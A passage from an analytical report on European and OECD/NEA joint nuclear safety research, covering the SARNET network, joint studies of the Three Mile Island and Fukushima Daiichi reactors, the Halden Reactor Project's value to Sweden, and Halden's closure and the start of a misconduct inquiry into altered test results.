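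LACOMECO gave its users a say in what happened at one laboratory for a few years, but did not make them owners. KIT presented the proposals to the panel, with its view of the benefits and risks of each. This was sensible because KIT knew what its equipment could do, but it also gave KIT considerable influence.

### After the European money ended

When the Commission's funding for SARNET stopped in March 2013, the network joined NUGENIA, an association under Belgian law for research on current reactor types. NUGENIA had more than 100 members by the end of 2016, and SARNET became one of its eight technical areas. IRSN continued to coordinate the area until the Spanish research centre CIEMAT took over, a change that NUGENIA approved in December 2018, according to NUGENIA's *TA2 UPDATE* (2019).

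SARNET's members still hold a conference and a training course every two years, update the research priorities and prepare new projects. Van Dorsselaere and colleagues call this arrangement self-sustaining, but their list of projects suggests that the network still needed outside money for most large experiments. The members themselves paid for CoreSOAR, a review of existing knowledge about damaged cores, and for QUESA, in which six organisations calculated a new QUENCH test. The test itself belonged to SAFEST, which had European funding. European money also supported IVMR's experiments and ALISA, which gave European and Chinese researchers access to each other's facilities.

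### A network or one large experiment?

Phebus's main advantage was that it could reveal effects nobody had thought to look for. *The objectives of the Phébus FP experimental programme and main findings* argues for experiments that cover a whole accident for this reason. Researchers who test each process separately have to assume that the results can simply be added together, and they cannot be sure that they have included everything important. The barium results support this argument. Before FPT-0, a network that ranks known issues would have had no reason to list early iodine gas.

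The five tests were too few to explain their results. FPT-2 differed from FPT-1 in its steam supply, fuel burn-up, boric acid and sump chemistry. FPT-3 used a different control rod, but also went back to an acidic sump and fuel with a lower burn-up. A difference in results between two tests could therefore have several causes. With the small rigs, researchers could change one condition at a time and repeat a test, and many laboratories could afford such a rig.

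SARNET also trained people. Over eight years, it paid for 52 research visits averaging about three months. Its second phase produced 101 journal papers and 262 conference presentations. These figures come from the organisation that coordinated the network, and they measure activity more than improvements in safety.

Without Phebus, the smaller laboratories would probably have gone on refining the wrong assumptions about iodine, but their work was needed to explain what Phebus measured. A network of laboratories is much easier to keep going than a large test facility. SARNET was active throughout the years when IRSN hoped to run more tests at Phebus, yet its members did not raise the money for them. They can still study a new fuel or control rod material piece by piece, but Europe has probably lost its only means of testing the whole accident sequence with real fuel.

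## How were the damaged reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi studied jointly?

Each Phebus bundle held about 20 fuel rods, while the core of Three Mile Island unit 2 held about 37,000. A damaged power reactor shows how a full-size core melts in a real pressure vessel, with all the guide tubes, supports and welds that small experiments simplify or leave out. This evidence comes only from accidents, because no government would melt a power reactor's core deliberately.

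An accident is a poor experiment, though, because nobody chose the starting conditions, many instruments fail just when researchers most need them, and nobody can repeat it. Access is also difficult. The owner decides when anyone may enter, and its crews may break up the evidence as they clean up. The host state licenses the work, often pays for much of it and controls the export of radioactive samples. Other countries can study the damaged reactor only on terms that the owner and the host state both accept.

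### Sharing the core of Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Engineers first saw the damage in July 1982, when they lowered a camera into the reactor vessel and found a cavity where the top of the core had been. Later examinations showed that about 40 per cent of the core had reached melting temperatures and about 19 tonnes of molten material had flowed to the bottom of the vessel.

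American laboratories did most of the early work on the Three Mile Island core. Through the CSNI, laboratories in other member countries also received samples, which gave them rare experience with real debris and gave the Americans independent results to compare with their own. The committee also organised an exercise in which teams used the same data to simulate the accident with their own codes. The codes of the time simulated the loss of water and the first heating of the fuel better than the later movement of the melt.

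The NEA's Vessel Investigation Project, which ran from 1988 to 1993, examined why molten material had not broken through the reactor vessel at Three Mile Island. The United States, Japan and nine European countries sponsored it. Workers cut 15 prism-shaped steel samples from the lower head, the vessel's bowl-shaped bottom. Heat changes the structure of steel, so laboratories could estimate how hot each sample had been.

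A report to the NRC on the steel samples found that four had reached temperatures as high as 1,100°C and then cooled by 10 to 100 degrees a minute. Parts of two adjacent samples had passed 727°C, the temperature at which the steel's structure starts to change. One laboratory found signs of similar heating in another sample that was not near the others, which is a reason to treat the map of the damage with some caution.

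The samples showed a hot spot about a metre across. Its inner surface stayed at about 1,100°C for roughly 30 minutes. In the four hours after the melt arrived, the pressure in the vessel varied between about 85 and 150 bar. Steel loses most of its strength at that temperature, so the cooler metal around the hot spot probably carried the load.

A second report to the NRC lists four types of failure that analysts considered when estimating how close the vessel came to failing. An instrument tube in the lower head could rupture or be forced out, the whole head could give way, or the head could fail only at the hot spot. The analysts used data from the steel, the tubes and the debris. Calculations that left out any extra cooling of the debris predicted that the vessel would fail.

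Since the vessel survived and the hot steel had cooled quickly, researchers inferred that water had entered cracks in the debris or a gap between the debris and the steel. The project showed that a vessel could survive a large melt, but because nobody had seen the water enter, it did not produce a safety margin that other plants could rely on. NEA members later paid for experiments on the same problem, including RASPLAV in Russia and tests of failing vessel heads at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

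### The Fukushima projects

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. They were boiling water reactors, whose vessels contain different structures from the vessel at Three Mile Island, and each accident progressed differently. In 2012 the NEA warned that members might have to revisit some conclusions of earlier research projects once they understood the accident.

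Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy proposed the first joint study, BSAF, and the CSNI supported it. Six more projects or project phases followed. The dates come mainly from the NEA's list of joint projects.

| Project | Dates | Members | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAF | 2012–2015 | 8 countries | Reconstruct the first six days in all three reactors |
| BSAF-2 | 2015–2018 | 11 countries | Extend this to three weeks and follow the fission products |
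| PreADES | 2017–2021 | – | Prepare for the analysis of fuel debris |
| TCOFF | 2017–2020 | – | Improve data on how reactor materials melt and react with each other |
| ARC-F | 2019–2022 | – | Refine the reconstructions and collect data from the buildings |
| TCOFF-2 | 2022–2027 | 12 organisations from six countries and the European Commission | Extend TCOFF to other reactors and new fuels |
| FACE | 2022–2026 | 12 countries and the European Commission | Combine accident analysis, debris research and data sharing |

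The Institute of Applied Energy in Tokyo ran BSAF. Naito, who worked there, describes a common database for the first phase. Fifteen organisations took part in that phase. China joined the second phase although it is not an NEA member. Russia took part in both phases but is not a member of FACE, which began after Russia was suspended from the agency.

*1F 建屋と格納容器から得られる情報の分析プロジェクト（ARC-F）* (2020) describes ARC-F as both a follow-up to BSAF and a way for Japanese and foreign experts to exchange information. The project gave its members two databases of publicly available documents and sample records from the plant. At its final meeting in January 2022, members agreed on the work that would continue in FACE, which also took over activities from PreADES (NEA, 2022). The NEA's *TCOFF-2 project members meet in Tokyo to review progress* (2026) reports that TCOFF-2 now runs until 2027.

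These projects cost the members little in fees. The NEA's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* gives budgets of €160,000 and €270,000 for the two phases of BSAF. The agency's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Accident Information Collection and Evaluation (FACE) Project* gives a budget of €717,175 for FACE. Together, the three budgets are about the cost of two experiments at PKL. The teams mostly used codes and staff they already had, while the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), carried out the expensive inspections.

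Foreign members depend on what TEPCO and the Japanese authorities find and choose to share. The NEA's *Post-Fukushima Daiichi accident nuclear safety project FACE begins* (2022) reports that Japanese organisations came to the first FACE meeting with new findings they wanted the project to study, including the contamination of the shield plugs, the heavy concrete covers above the reactors.

Members have had much less access to the debris itself. FACE organised a comparison in which ten laboratories, including ones in Idaho and Cadarache, analysed simulated debris (NEA). This lets them test their methods before real samples arrive, but simulated debris cannot show what happened in the reactor. About 90 experts also discussed the accident research at a meeting in Korea (NEA, *Shaping future research on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant accident*, 2025).

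### How to reconstruct an accident

An analyst starts with a model of the plant and a list of what operators did and when. The code calculates water levels, temperatures, the melting of the core and the spread of fission products. The analyst compares the results with the surviving measurements, changes uncertain inputs such as the size of a leak, and runs the code again.

The uncertain inputs mattered a great deal at Fukushima. In unit 1, operators could read the pressure in the reactor vessel only twice between 5 and 12 hours after the shutdown. The vessel lost its pressure during that time, but no instrument recorded how. Two teams assumed that a main steam pipe had burst, while the others assumed leaks through smaller openings. In all three units, nobody knew how much water from the fire engines had reached the core.

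In unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi, a steam-driven pump kept cooling the core for almost 70 hours without electricity or operator control. The pressure in the containment rose much less than expected from the core's heat. To match the readings, analysts had to assume that seawater from the tsunami had cooled the outside of the suppression chamber, a ring-shaped water tank that condenses steam. Inspectors found water in the surrounding room, but analysts still had to guess how much heat it had removed.

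Twelve of the fourteen partners in BSAF-2 simulated at least one of the accidents from core damage to release. CEA studied only the reaction between molten core material and concrete, and GRS worked backwards from radiation measurements. The table gives the results from the NEA's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant* (2021). Times are counted from the shutdown.

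| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel fails (hours) | 7–17 | 83–129 in most calculations, 441 in one, never in another | 43–102 |
| Debris that leaves the vessel (tonnes) | 111–196 | 16–161 in most calculations | 21–244 |

The range for unit 1 leaves out CEA's figure, which covers only part of the floor, and IRSN's, which includes the steel of the vessel's bottom.

The teams agreed most about unit 1. All of them calculated that almost the whole core had melted and that nearly all of it had left the vessel. For unit 2, they agreed that the core began to overheat at about 75 hours. The teams that calculated more than 800 kilograms of hydrogen came closest to the measured containment pressure. They disagreed much more about where the debris had ended up.

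Unit 3 had battery power after the tsunami, so it had the best measurements. Even so, the largest estimate of the amount of debris outside its reactor vessel was more than eleven times the smallest. A pressure reading helps constrain estimates of how much gas was in the containment, but different combinations of steam, hydrogen and leakage can produce the same pressure. Each combination implies a different amount of melted fuel in a different place.

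The choice of code does not explain all of the scatter. Seven of the twelve teams used versions of the American code MELCOR, including five of the teams that studied unit 2. Four of those five calculated that the vessel failed, at 83, 86, 105 and 441 hours, and the fifth calculated no failure. This is the user effect again, but here analysts also had to choose many of the accident's conditions, in addition to the model's settings.

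### What the inspections have confirmed and overturned

TEPCO first examined the reactors from outside with detectors for muons, which are particles produced by cosmic rays. Dense material blocks more muons than empty space does, so the detectors can produce a rough image of a reactor's contents. The images showed little fuel left in the original core region of any unit. Dense material remained at the bottom of the vessels in units 2 and 3, but very little remained there in unit 1.

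The finding for unit 1 matched the calculations well. For unit 2, many codes had overestimated how much debris would flow out once the vessel failed. The unit 2 result also matters for emergency instructions, some of which tell operators to look for signs that the vessel has failed. The NEA concluded that these signs could mislead operators, because much of the debris may stay inside after the first failure.

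Cameras then showed debris below all three vessels. This settled a disagreement among teams in the first phase of BSAF about whether the vessels of units 2 and 3 had failed. In unit 3 the debris was up to 2.5 metres deep.

In April 2026 TEPCO looked directly inside a damaged vessel for the first time. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *후쿠시마원전 내 압력용기 15년만 첫 조사…“녹아내린 핵연료 잔해 확인”*, relaying a report by the Asahi newspaper, says staff passed a fibre-optic camera through a pipe into unit 2, filmed six metres of the steel wall that had surrounded the fuel, and found no large deformation. Radiation was stronger below the fuel's original position, which a TEPCO executive said supported the expectation of considerable debris in the vessel. A month earlier, a small drone had filmed the melted bottom of unit 3's vessel. Both findings agree with the muon images, but neither gives the mass of the debris.

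The calculations did worse on concrete. Almost all of them predicted that the melt in unit 1 would still be eroding the floor and walls after 500 hours. In 2021 the NEA called this unrealistic, at least for the walls, because inspections had shown that the pedestal, the concrete cylinder that supports the vessel, was mostly intact. But in 2022 and 2023 TEPCO's underwater robots filmed the pedestal's base, and the footage showed that much of the concrete was gone while the steel reinforcing bars were still standing. The NEA's judgement was premature, and the codes had not predicted this kind of damage either.

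For unit 2, four teams calculated that molten fuel kept eroding the concrete, and the others calculated no erosion. Inspections up to 2021 suggested little or no erosion. A study reported in The Mainichi's *Radioactive cesium from 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster spread over wide area* (2026) could complicate this. It links glassy, caesium-rich particles found across Fukushima Prefecture to melted concrete and dates most of them to four days after the earthquake. Unit 2's containment lost pressure that day, but fuel in unit 3 had also melted by then, so the date alone does not identify the source.

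Samples of the debris have so far added little. The second one, which TEPCO removed from the floor of unit 2's pedestal in April 2025, weighed 0.187 grams, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025). TEPCO has removed about 0.9 grams in total, roughly a billionth of the estimated 880 tonnes in the three units. The programme of *1F fuel debris 2* (2026), a conference session in September, includes a study by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and TEPCO of how the sampled debris formed. Such work can show what materials melted together and perhaps how quickly they cooled, but two small pieces from one area cannot represent the whole core.

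### Could the teams have fitted their models to the answer?

A reconstruction can look accurate because analysts adjusted it to match the measurements, as the BSAF teams often did. They varied the timing and amount of water from the fire engines to fit the plant readings. The measured containment pressure in unit 2 fell at about 89 hours, so every team put a leak into its model at that time. The calculated pressure then fell too, but this is not evidence that the codes can predict when a containment will fail.

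*Overview and outcomes of the OECD/NEA benchmark study of the accident* acknowledges that different accident scenarios for unit 1 fit the few available measurements. Adding more teams can show how widely the possible explanations vary, but it cannot identify the right one, especially if most teams use the same code.

Nobody knew the final state of the reactors when BSAF began, so teams could not fit their models to it. The NEA describes the first phase as "a sort of blind test", although teams had the pressure readings and so worked with more information than in a blind prediction at a test loop. Later inspections supported the teams' common result for unit 1 and showed which of their competing results for units 2 and 3 were wrong.

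The teams' results varied less in the second phase than in the first. The NEA attributes this to the analysts' growing experience with boiling water reactors. That is probably part of the reason, since much of the earlier work on severe accidents had concentrated on Three Mile Island, a pressurized water reactor. But the analyses were also less independent, because the teams had by then seen each other's results and many of TEPCO's findings. Either could have brought their results closer together without making the codes better at predicting an accident.

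The teams also checked their results against measurements they had used less in building the scenarios. They converted the calculated fission products into radiation levels inside the containment and compared these with the detector readings. In unit 2, the timing agreed fairly well, but most teams' figures for the suppression chamber were three to four times too high. The conversion was uncertain enough to explain such a difference.

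GRS and Japanese researchers estimated the release to the environment by working backwards from radiation readings on land and samples from the sea. The calculated caesium releases from unit 1 after operators vented the containment ranged from 6 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ becquerels, a factor of about 80. The NEA considered this reasonably good agreement with the estimates based on measurements, although the range would be wide for deciding which towns to evacuate.

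The backward estimates depend on the weather data. Sandia calculated where the caesium would have fallen and got significantly different patterns from different weather records. It chose the record that seemed most appropriate, which again allows tuning. Even the release that GRS had derived from measurements did not reproduce the pattern on the ground. ARC-F had the same difficulty and left the uncertainty in the weather data for later work (NEA, 2021).

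For a stricter test, teams could publish their expected debris locations, with a range of uncertainty, before each inspection and leave them unchanged until TEPCO releases its findings. The next inspection has already begun. IRID (2026), the Japanese research institute for decommissioning, delivered a 22-metre robot arm to the plant in April. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that TEPCO inserted the arm into unit 2's containment on 2 October for a survey of about half a year, and expects to collect several grams of debris from 2027. FACE, the project best placed to collect the teams' predictions, was due to end in July.

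## What did members gain from sixty years of the Halden Reactor Project?

At Halden, in southern Norway, members of the NEA's oldest joint project could measure fuel while it was inside a working reactor, whereas foreign members of the Fukushima projects had to work out what the fuel had done from a few surviving readings. Halden's members funded the work through three-year programmes that began in 1958. The reactor's owner, Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), closed it in 2018.

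*Evaluation of the Swedish participation in the Halden Reactor Project 2006–2014* (Eriksson, Olsson and Hallonsten, 2016) is the main independent account of the project's value. It describes how Norway first planned the reactor with the Netherlands, which withdrew once research reactors became available in the United States. Norway built the reactor alone, and in 1958, a year before it was fully operational, twelve countries including Norway agreed to use it together. Norway later found oil and gave up its plans for nuclear power, but continued to host research for countries with nuclear power plants. By 2016 the project had 19 member countries and more than 130 participating organisations.

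### Why measure inside the core?

The reactor stood inside a mountain and could produce 25 megawatts of heat, some of which went to a nearby mill as steam. Experiments could occupy about 30 of the core's approximately 300 fuel positions. Heavy water cooled the core at 33 bar, far below the pressure in most power plants. *Technical Capabilities for Fuel and Material Irradiation Testing at the Halden Reactor* (Tverberg, Wiesenack et al., 2005) describes ten separate loops in which staff could reproduce the conditions of commercial reactors.

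Staff placed the test rods in rigs fitted with instruments. A thermocouple in the centre of the pellets could measure temperatures up to about 1,600°C. To measure how much a rod lengthened, staff fixed a small magnetic core to its end and surrounded the core with coils. When the rod lengthened, the core moved and changed the signal from the coils. The same device could measure gas pressure if the core sat on a bellows connected to the inside of the rod.

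Such measurements were rare because the sensors had to work for long periods in intense heat and radiation. Taking a rod out and examining it in a hot cell is easier, but this shows only its final state. An examiner can tell how much gas the fuel has released, for example, but not the temperature at which the release began. At Halden, analysts could read both from the same rod while the fuel was releasing gas. Staff could also fit sensors to used rods from power plants, so members could test the fuel they actually burned.

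Years of temperature readings allowed the Halden team to calculate how well uranium oxide conducts heat as it ages:

λ = 4040 / (464 + 16B + (1 − 0.0032B)T) + 0.0132e^(0.00188T)

Here λ is the conductivity in watts per metre per kelvin, T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and B is the burn-up in megawatt-days per kilogram of uranium oxide. At 1,000°C, the formula gives 2.85 for fresh fuel and 2.01 at a burn-up of 50, a drop of about 30 per cent. Old fuel therefore runs hotter than new fuel at the same power and holds more heat when an accident starts. A code that omits the effect of burn-up will start its accident calculation from the wrong temperature.

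### What members paid

About half of the tests in the reactor were part of the joint programme. The rest were done under private contracts, in which one or more customers paid for a test and owned the results. The figures in the table come from Eriksson and colleagues and include the control-room research.

| NOK million | 2006–2008 | 2009–2011 | 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint programme budget | 345.5 | 377.7 | 418.0 |
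| Sweden's fee | 16.7 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Private contracts, all customers | – | 432.3 | 477.0 |
| Private contracts, Swedish customers | – | 36.4 | 15.8 |

Unlike FIDES-II, Halden had a formula for its fees. The size of a country's nuclear power sector counted for 50 per cent, its gross domestic product (GDP) for 20 per cent and its GDP per person for 30 per cent. Sweden and Finland paid extra because, as neighbours, they expected to benefit more. Without this surcharge, Sweden would have paid about 12 million kroner for 2012 to 2014 instead of 20 million. The Swedish regulator, SSM, usually covered about 60 per cent of the fee and industry the rest. Part of the payment was in fuel samples and the working time of plant operators.

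Before each programme, Halden staff visited the members with a long list of possible tests and a scoring table. The board approved the final selection. Results usually stayed confidential for five years.

### Fuel that fell out of its cladding

The best-known Halden tests of recent decades are the loss-of-coolant series IFA-650. When a rod overheats in such an accident, the gas inside can swell the softened cladding until it bursts. The rules for this accident rested largely on experiments with fresh fuel, while power plants had moved to new cladding alloys and much higher burn-ups. According to the NEA's *Safety Significance of the Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010), experts from regulators, utilities and fuel suppliers wanted to know how far broken fuel would move inside a swollen rod and whether the cladding near the burst would absorb hydrogen, which makes it brittle.

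Staff put a single rod about 50 centimetres long into a pressurised flask in the core. A low level of fission in the rod simulated decay heat, and an electric heater around it simulated the heat from neighbouring rods. Staff started the accident by opening a line at the bottom of the flask to let the water escape.

For the fourth test, on 25 April 2006, Framatome supplied a piece of fuel rod from a commercial reactor. Its burn-up was 92,000 megawatt-days per tonne, whereas some countries allowed a rod average of 60,000 to 70,000. The cladding began to swell about 265 seconds after the water started to escape and burst at 336 seconds, at just under 790°C. The temperature then fell at the upper thermocouples and rose at a lower one, because hot fuel had fallen from the top of the rod. A later scan showed that about 19 centimetres of fuel was missing from the top. Some had collected in the swollen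 part of the cladding, and some had fallen out of the rod to the bottom of the flask. Part of the fuel had turned to fine powder.

The result worried regulators because fuel had escaped at a temperature about 400 degrees below the cladding limit, and loose fragments might block the flow of cooling water. *Simulation of ballooning & relocation in the Halden LOCA tests with Fraptran*, a Belgian study, calls the movement of fuel "unexpectedly large".

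### Could the same thing happen in a power plant?

The NEA's safety committee asked its fuel experts how the tests should affect regulation. Several of the experts doubted that the fourth test resembled a real accident. The heater warmed the rod evenly from all sides, which produces a larger balloon. In a power plant, neighbouring rods would limit the swelling. The test rod also had a large gas reservoir close to the balloon, so more gas was available to push the fuel out. In a full-length rod, the gas may have to travel several metres past tightly packed pellets.

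The test fuel also contained an unusually large share of the porous, fine-grained material that forms in the outer part of a pellet at very high burn-up. This material made up more than 42 per cent of the fuel, while EDF had found only 4 to 7 per cent in its own rods with burn-ups of 72,000 to 82,000.

Halden's planners had chosen many of these conditions to produce a large balloon, so that they could study what happened inside it. Some of the conditions can also occur in power plants. A core probably always contains a few rods at the right pressure for a large balloon, and modern cladding is designed to resist corrosion and stay ductile, like the cladding in the test.

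Other tests in the series helped narrow the disagreement. In April 2009 the team tested similar fuel at a higher temperature and got much the same result, so the fourth test's result was not a one-off. In the fifth test, the point of highest power was about 10 centimetres lower in the rod, and the balloon stayed small and much less fuel moved. The third test failed early because welding a thermocouple to the cladding had created a weak spot. By 2009 the team had used all four pieces of the very high burn-up fuel, so it could not repeat the test again.

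The experts judged that little fuel would escape at burn-ups up to about 60,000 to 65,000, but that regulators should settle the question before allowing higher burn-ups. They asked for more tests on fuel closer to normal use. They were also somewhat reassured by the 2009 test, which released much less iodine than American regulatory guidance assumes. A Halden scientist drafted the group's report, with contributions from experts from regulators, utilities and a fuel supplier. His role probably did not distort the conclusions much, since the report prominently criticises the tests.

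The Swedish regulator, SSM, asked plant owners to show that their reactors were still safe in light of the series' new results. In 2013 it questioned the Ringhals plant about a new Russian fuel, because the accident data covered hollow pellets and the fuel had solid ones. Ringhals pointed to tests at Halden and at the Russian reactor MIR in which both types had behaved alike, and SSM accepted the answer. SSM also published a study by Manngård (2014) that checked an accident code against three tests in the series, and the NEA's *Benchmarking Calculations on Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010) compared several codes with the series.

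### Operators in a simulated control room

The other part of the Halden programme studied people, and interest in this work grew after Three Mile Island, where operators had received an overwhelming amount of information. In 1983 the project opened the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory (HAMMLAB), a control room connected to a simulated power plant. Researchers could record what operators did, said and looked at, and match this with events in the simulated plant. The laboratory's later simulators copied the Swedish reactors Forsmark 3 and Ringhals 3, and Swedish operators often took part in the experiments.

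Between 2012 and 2014, researchers used such experiments to develop SCORE, a method for judging how well a team and its control room work together. In one exercise, control-room operators and the plant's emergency organisation had to handle a severe accident together. KSU, the company that trains Sweden's reactor operators, used the exercise unchanged with 14 teams in 2016. KSU evaluated the exercise and found that the difficulty was right and that the teams met the learning objectives. This is good evidence that the exercise was usable, but it does not show that the teams would do better in a real accident.

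KSU also concluded from Halden's simulators that a more lifelike simulator does not necessarily help operators learn. They may understand the plant better if the display shows clearly what is happening in the process, even if it looks less like their own control room.

Utilities found much of the other control-room research too abstract to apply. They seldom replace a control room, and suppliers prefer to sell complete systems. Swedish and Finnish utilities therefore paid for a separate group to turn Halden's results into specifications. One of the group's designs for presenting alarms went into the order for an upgrade at Oskarshamn 2. Halden was also easier to replace in this field, since Finland's research institute VTT had similar capabilities.

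### What Sweden could trace

SSM commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy Oxford Research. Eriksson and colleagues read budgets, contracts and attendance lists, searched Halden's reports for Swedish involvement and visited the site. They interviewed users and tried to trace each result step by step to a decision in Sweden. For comparison, they spoke to people in Finland and Switzerland.

Sweden paid 4.9 per cent of the joint budget from 2006 to 2014 but was involved in 71 of Halden's 259 working reports, or 27 per cent. Much of this involvement came through experiments with Swedish fuel, materials or operators, which made the results easier to apply in Sweden. The count includes some private work on control rooms, so it somewhat overstates what Sweden received for its fee.

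The clearest financial benefit came from tests in the early 2000s on metal from old Swedish control rods. Several plants were about to replace their standpipes, which were made of matching material. The tests showed little damage, so the owners left the standpipes in place and saved several million Swedish kronor per plant. The savings probably covered at least a year of Sweden's fee. However, this account relies heavily on one specialist at Ringhals, and the tests took place before the period under evaluation.

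Most other benefits were harder to trace. Halden often delivered raw data, which companies combined with their own analyses and other tests before making a decision. Private contracts were confidential. The evaluators also could not count citations in the usual way, because Halden published little in journals. Swedish universities gained almost nothing from the membership.

Members gained skills and contacts, but unevenly. The manager of SCIP, the joint project on used fuel at Studsvik, had done doctoral research at Halden in the 1990s and later handled Studsvik's dealings with the project. Eriksson and colleagues found several such people, who made more use of Halden because they knew whom to call there. But the team identified only two Swedish researchers whom Halden had hosted for longer stays during the nine years. Nobody has a good way to measure the value of these contacts, and some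 would have formed anyway through private contracts or other conferences.

Finland and Switzerland had researchers at home working full-time on subjects related to Halden, while SSM had only a few staff who followed the project alongside other duties. How much a member gained therefore depended partly on what it spent beyond the fee.

### What would Sweden have done without Halden?

Eriksson and colleagues concluded that the same money would have achieved almost nothing if spent on domestic research in Sweden. This is convincing, because a fee of about 6 million kroner a year could not have paid for a test reactor, but Sweden could also have stayed outside as a free rider and waited for the results. The project would probably have continued without Sweden, which supplied less than 5 per cent of its budget. Besides the usual losses of a free rider, Sweden might have lost the right to place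 private contracts for the reactor, since Halden generally expected those customers to be members. It would eventually have seen much of the data, because organisations in NEA member countries can now request access to the project's full database, according to the NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*.

The members could not all have waited for results, because then there would have been none. The evaluation is therefore a stronger argument for having the Halden project than for any one country's membership in it.

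The evaluators had no financial stake in the reactor, but their client, SSM, was Sweden's signatory member. The report lists 41 interviewees, of whom 10 worked at Halden and most of the others used its results. They knew the project best but also had reasons to want it to continue. The evaluators also treated the extra money and staff time that members put into analysing Halden's data as a sign of its value, although these are also costs. The evaluation is still more credible than a project history by insiders, because the evaluators criticised the publication policy and SSM's own limited involvement.

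Private contracts are better evidence because companies chose to pay for them. Swedish customers spent 52 million kroner on them from 2009 to 2014, while Sweden's fee was 39 million. But their spending fell by more than half between the two programmes, which is hard to reconcile with the evaluators' description of Halden as almost indispensable. A few large tests in the earlier programme could explain the fall.

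Customers also trusted Halden's data, but a later investigation gave them some reason to doubt it. The investigation found misconduct in four private projects but none in the joint programme, according to the summary that Sneve (2020), of Norway's radiation safety authority, sent to the NRC.

Sweden's dependence had grown since 2005, when Studsvik shut down its last test reactor. Halden was then the only test reactor that Swedish organisations used routinely, and several interviewees did not know what the alternatives were. Eriksson and colleagues expected the Jules Horowitz reactor in France to offer similar tests once it was running. They also thought the members' large investments would put pressure on Norway to keep Halden open, and they recommended that Sweden continue to pay. IFE decided to close the reactor less than two years later.

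## Why did the Halden reactor close, and what misconduct came to light afterwards?

IFE, the institute that owned the Halden reactor, closed it in June 2018 because the institute could no longer carry the financial risk of running it. A year later, employees told managers that colleagues had altered results and test set-ups in work for private customers. Norway's nuclear regulator, now called DSA, had been worried about the institute's safety culture for years. It began intensified supervision in 2014, and this was still going on ten years later, according to DSA (2026).

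### The iodine release of October 2016

On 17 October 2016, during a maintenance shutdown, staff moved a test assembly from the reactor to a handling compartment. Three days later they detected radioactive gas there and found that several fuel rods were damaged. On the afternoon of 24 October, while staff were moving the damaged rods into separate storage, iodine escaped into the reactor hall and through the ventilation system to the outside.

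IRSN's *Information note on iodine releases associated with the October 2016 incident* (2017) gives the release as about 160 megabecquerels of iodine-131, or 5 per cent of the site's permitted annual release. IRSN belonged to the Halden project, but its figures came from the regulator. The regulator's team found no iodine contamination around the site.

The regulator objected more to the delay in reporting the release. *Hendingar i 2016* (2017), the annual review it published under its former name, Statens strålevern, states that IFE reported the release about 20 hours after discovering it. The regulator opened a case and regularly had staff on site until 2 December.

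Bøhmer (2017), a nuclear physicist who then led the environmental group Bellona, writes that the situation then became more worrying. IFE shut off the ventilation to contain the iodine, which led to a blockage in the circulation of the reactor's cooling water. IFE at first told the regulator that the situation was not abnormal. On 1 November it reported "a very special condition", with temperature changes that pointed to rising neutron levels in the core and a danger of hydrogen forming. It then asked for permission to reopen the valves, even though this would release more radioactivity.

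Bellona had campaigned against the reactor for about 30 years, and neither IRSN nor the regulator's annual review mentions the cooling problem. Bøhmer's account gives specific dates and details of what IFE reported, so it is probably right in outline. But Bellona (2018) later wrote that hydrogen had built up in the core, a stronger claim than Bøhmer's warning.

The release did not close the reactor, although experiments had still not resumed in April 2017. The reactor was running again by that December, when IFE shut it down early because of a leak in a gas line to a test rod (Statens strålevern (2018)).

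### Who carried the financial risk?

In March 2018 IFE found a fault in the first isolation valve on the water line leaving the reactor vessel. Suppliers needed 12 to 15 months to deliver a replacement, so the reactor could not restart before mid-2019. Its licence would expire at the end of 2020, and IFE had to apply for a new one during 2018.

World Nuclear News' *Norway considers future of Halden research reactor* reports that IFE had already spent months reviewing the reactor's future, including work on a new fee model for the joint project. IFE still concluded in April that the reactor needed much more money, and guarantees beyond the institute's means. The board opened talks with the government, but on 27 June decided not to restart the reactor or apply for a new licence.

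Members and private customers paid only for research, while IFE, the owner, carried the risk of breakdowns, idle months and falling demand. IFE is a self-owning foundation, so it has no shareholders to put in new capital. In its announcement, *IFE decides to close the Halden Reactor, but continues nuclear research activities* (2018), IFE reported losing more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years, mainly because of the market for the reactor's services.

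That is about €2.6 million a year, or roughly 7 per cent, at the exchange rates of the time, of the combined income from the joint programme and private contracts, which was almost NOK 300 million a year from 2012 to 2014. Moderately higher fees could have covered a loss of this size, but they would not have paid for large investments in a reactor almost 60 years old or protected IFE if another part failed. More than half of the income came from private contracts, and those customers could leave whenever a test ended.

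Bellona reported that the reactor needed $18 million in new income the following year to stay solvent. This would be far more than the past losses, but it is suspiciously close to IFE's seven-year total.

The Norwegian state could have taken on the risk. As host country, Norway already paid about 30 per cent of the joint programme, and the government gave IFE extra money in 2018. But IFE said it could count on state support only for waste management and decommissioning, not for further operation. Norway has no nuclear power plants, so a guarantee would mainly have helped other countries. The foreign members had more to gain from the reactor, but they had agreed only to share the cost of research.

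The employees' representatives on the board voted against closure. About 130 of IFE's 650 employees had jobs connected with the reactor, though IFE planned no redundancies and the government paid to keep staff with critical skills. According to IFE's 2022 annual report, the trade ministry appointed five of its seven directors and employees elected the other two. If the board had the same make-up in 2018, the ministry's appointees outvoted the staff.

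World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned* reports that Lightbridge, an American developer of metallic fuel, quickly moved its planned tests to the United States and praised the support it was getting there. IFE said that many countries regarded the reactor as a strategic asset. Bellona called the closure a happy day and argued that the state should spend the money on dismantling the reactor and storing its waste.

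### How staff altered the tests

In March and April 2019, IFE was interviewing employees as part of the reorganisation after the closure and planning to move the reactor's results into a new database. During this time, employees reported possible misconduct in old commercial projects. IFE treated the reports as whistleblowing and hired the investigation firm Kvamme Associates, which worked with a law firm and two independent technical experts.

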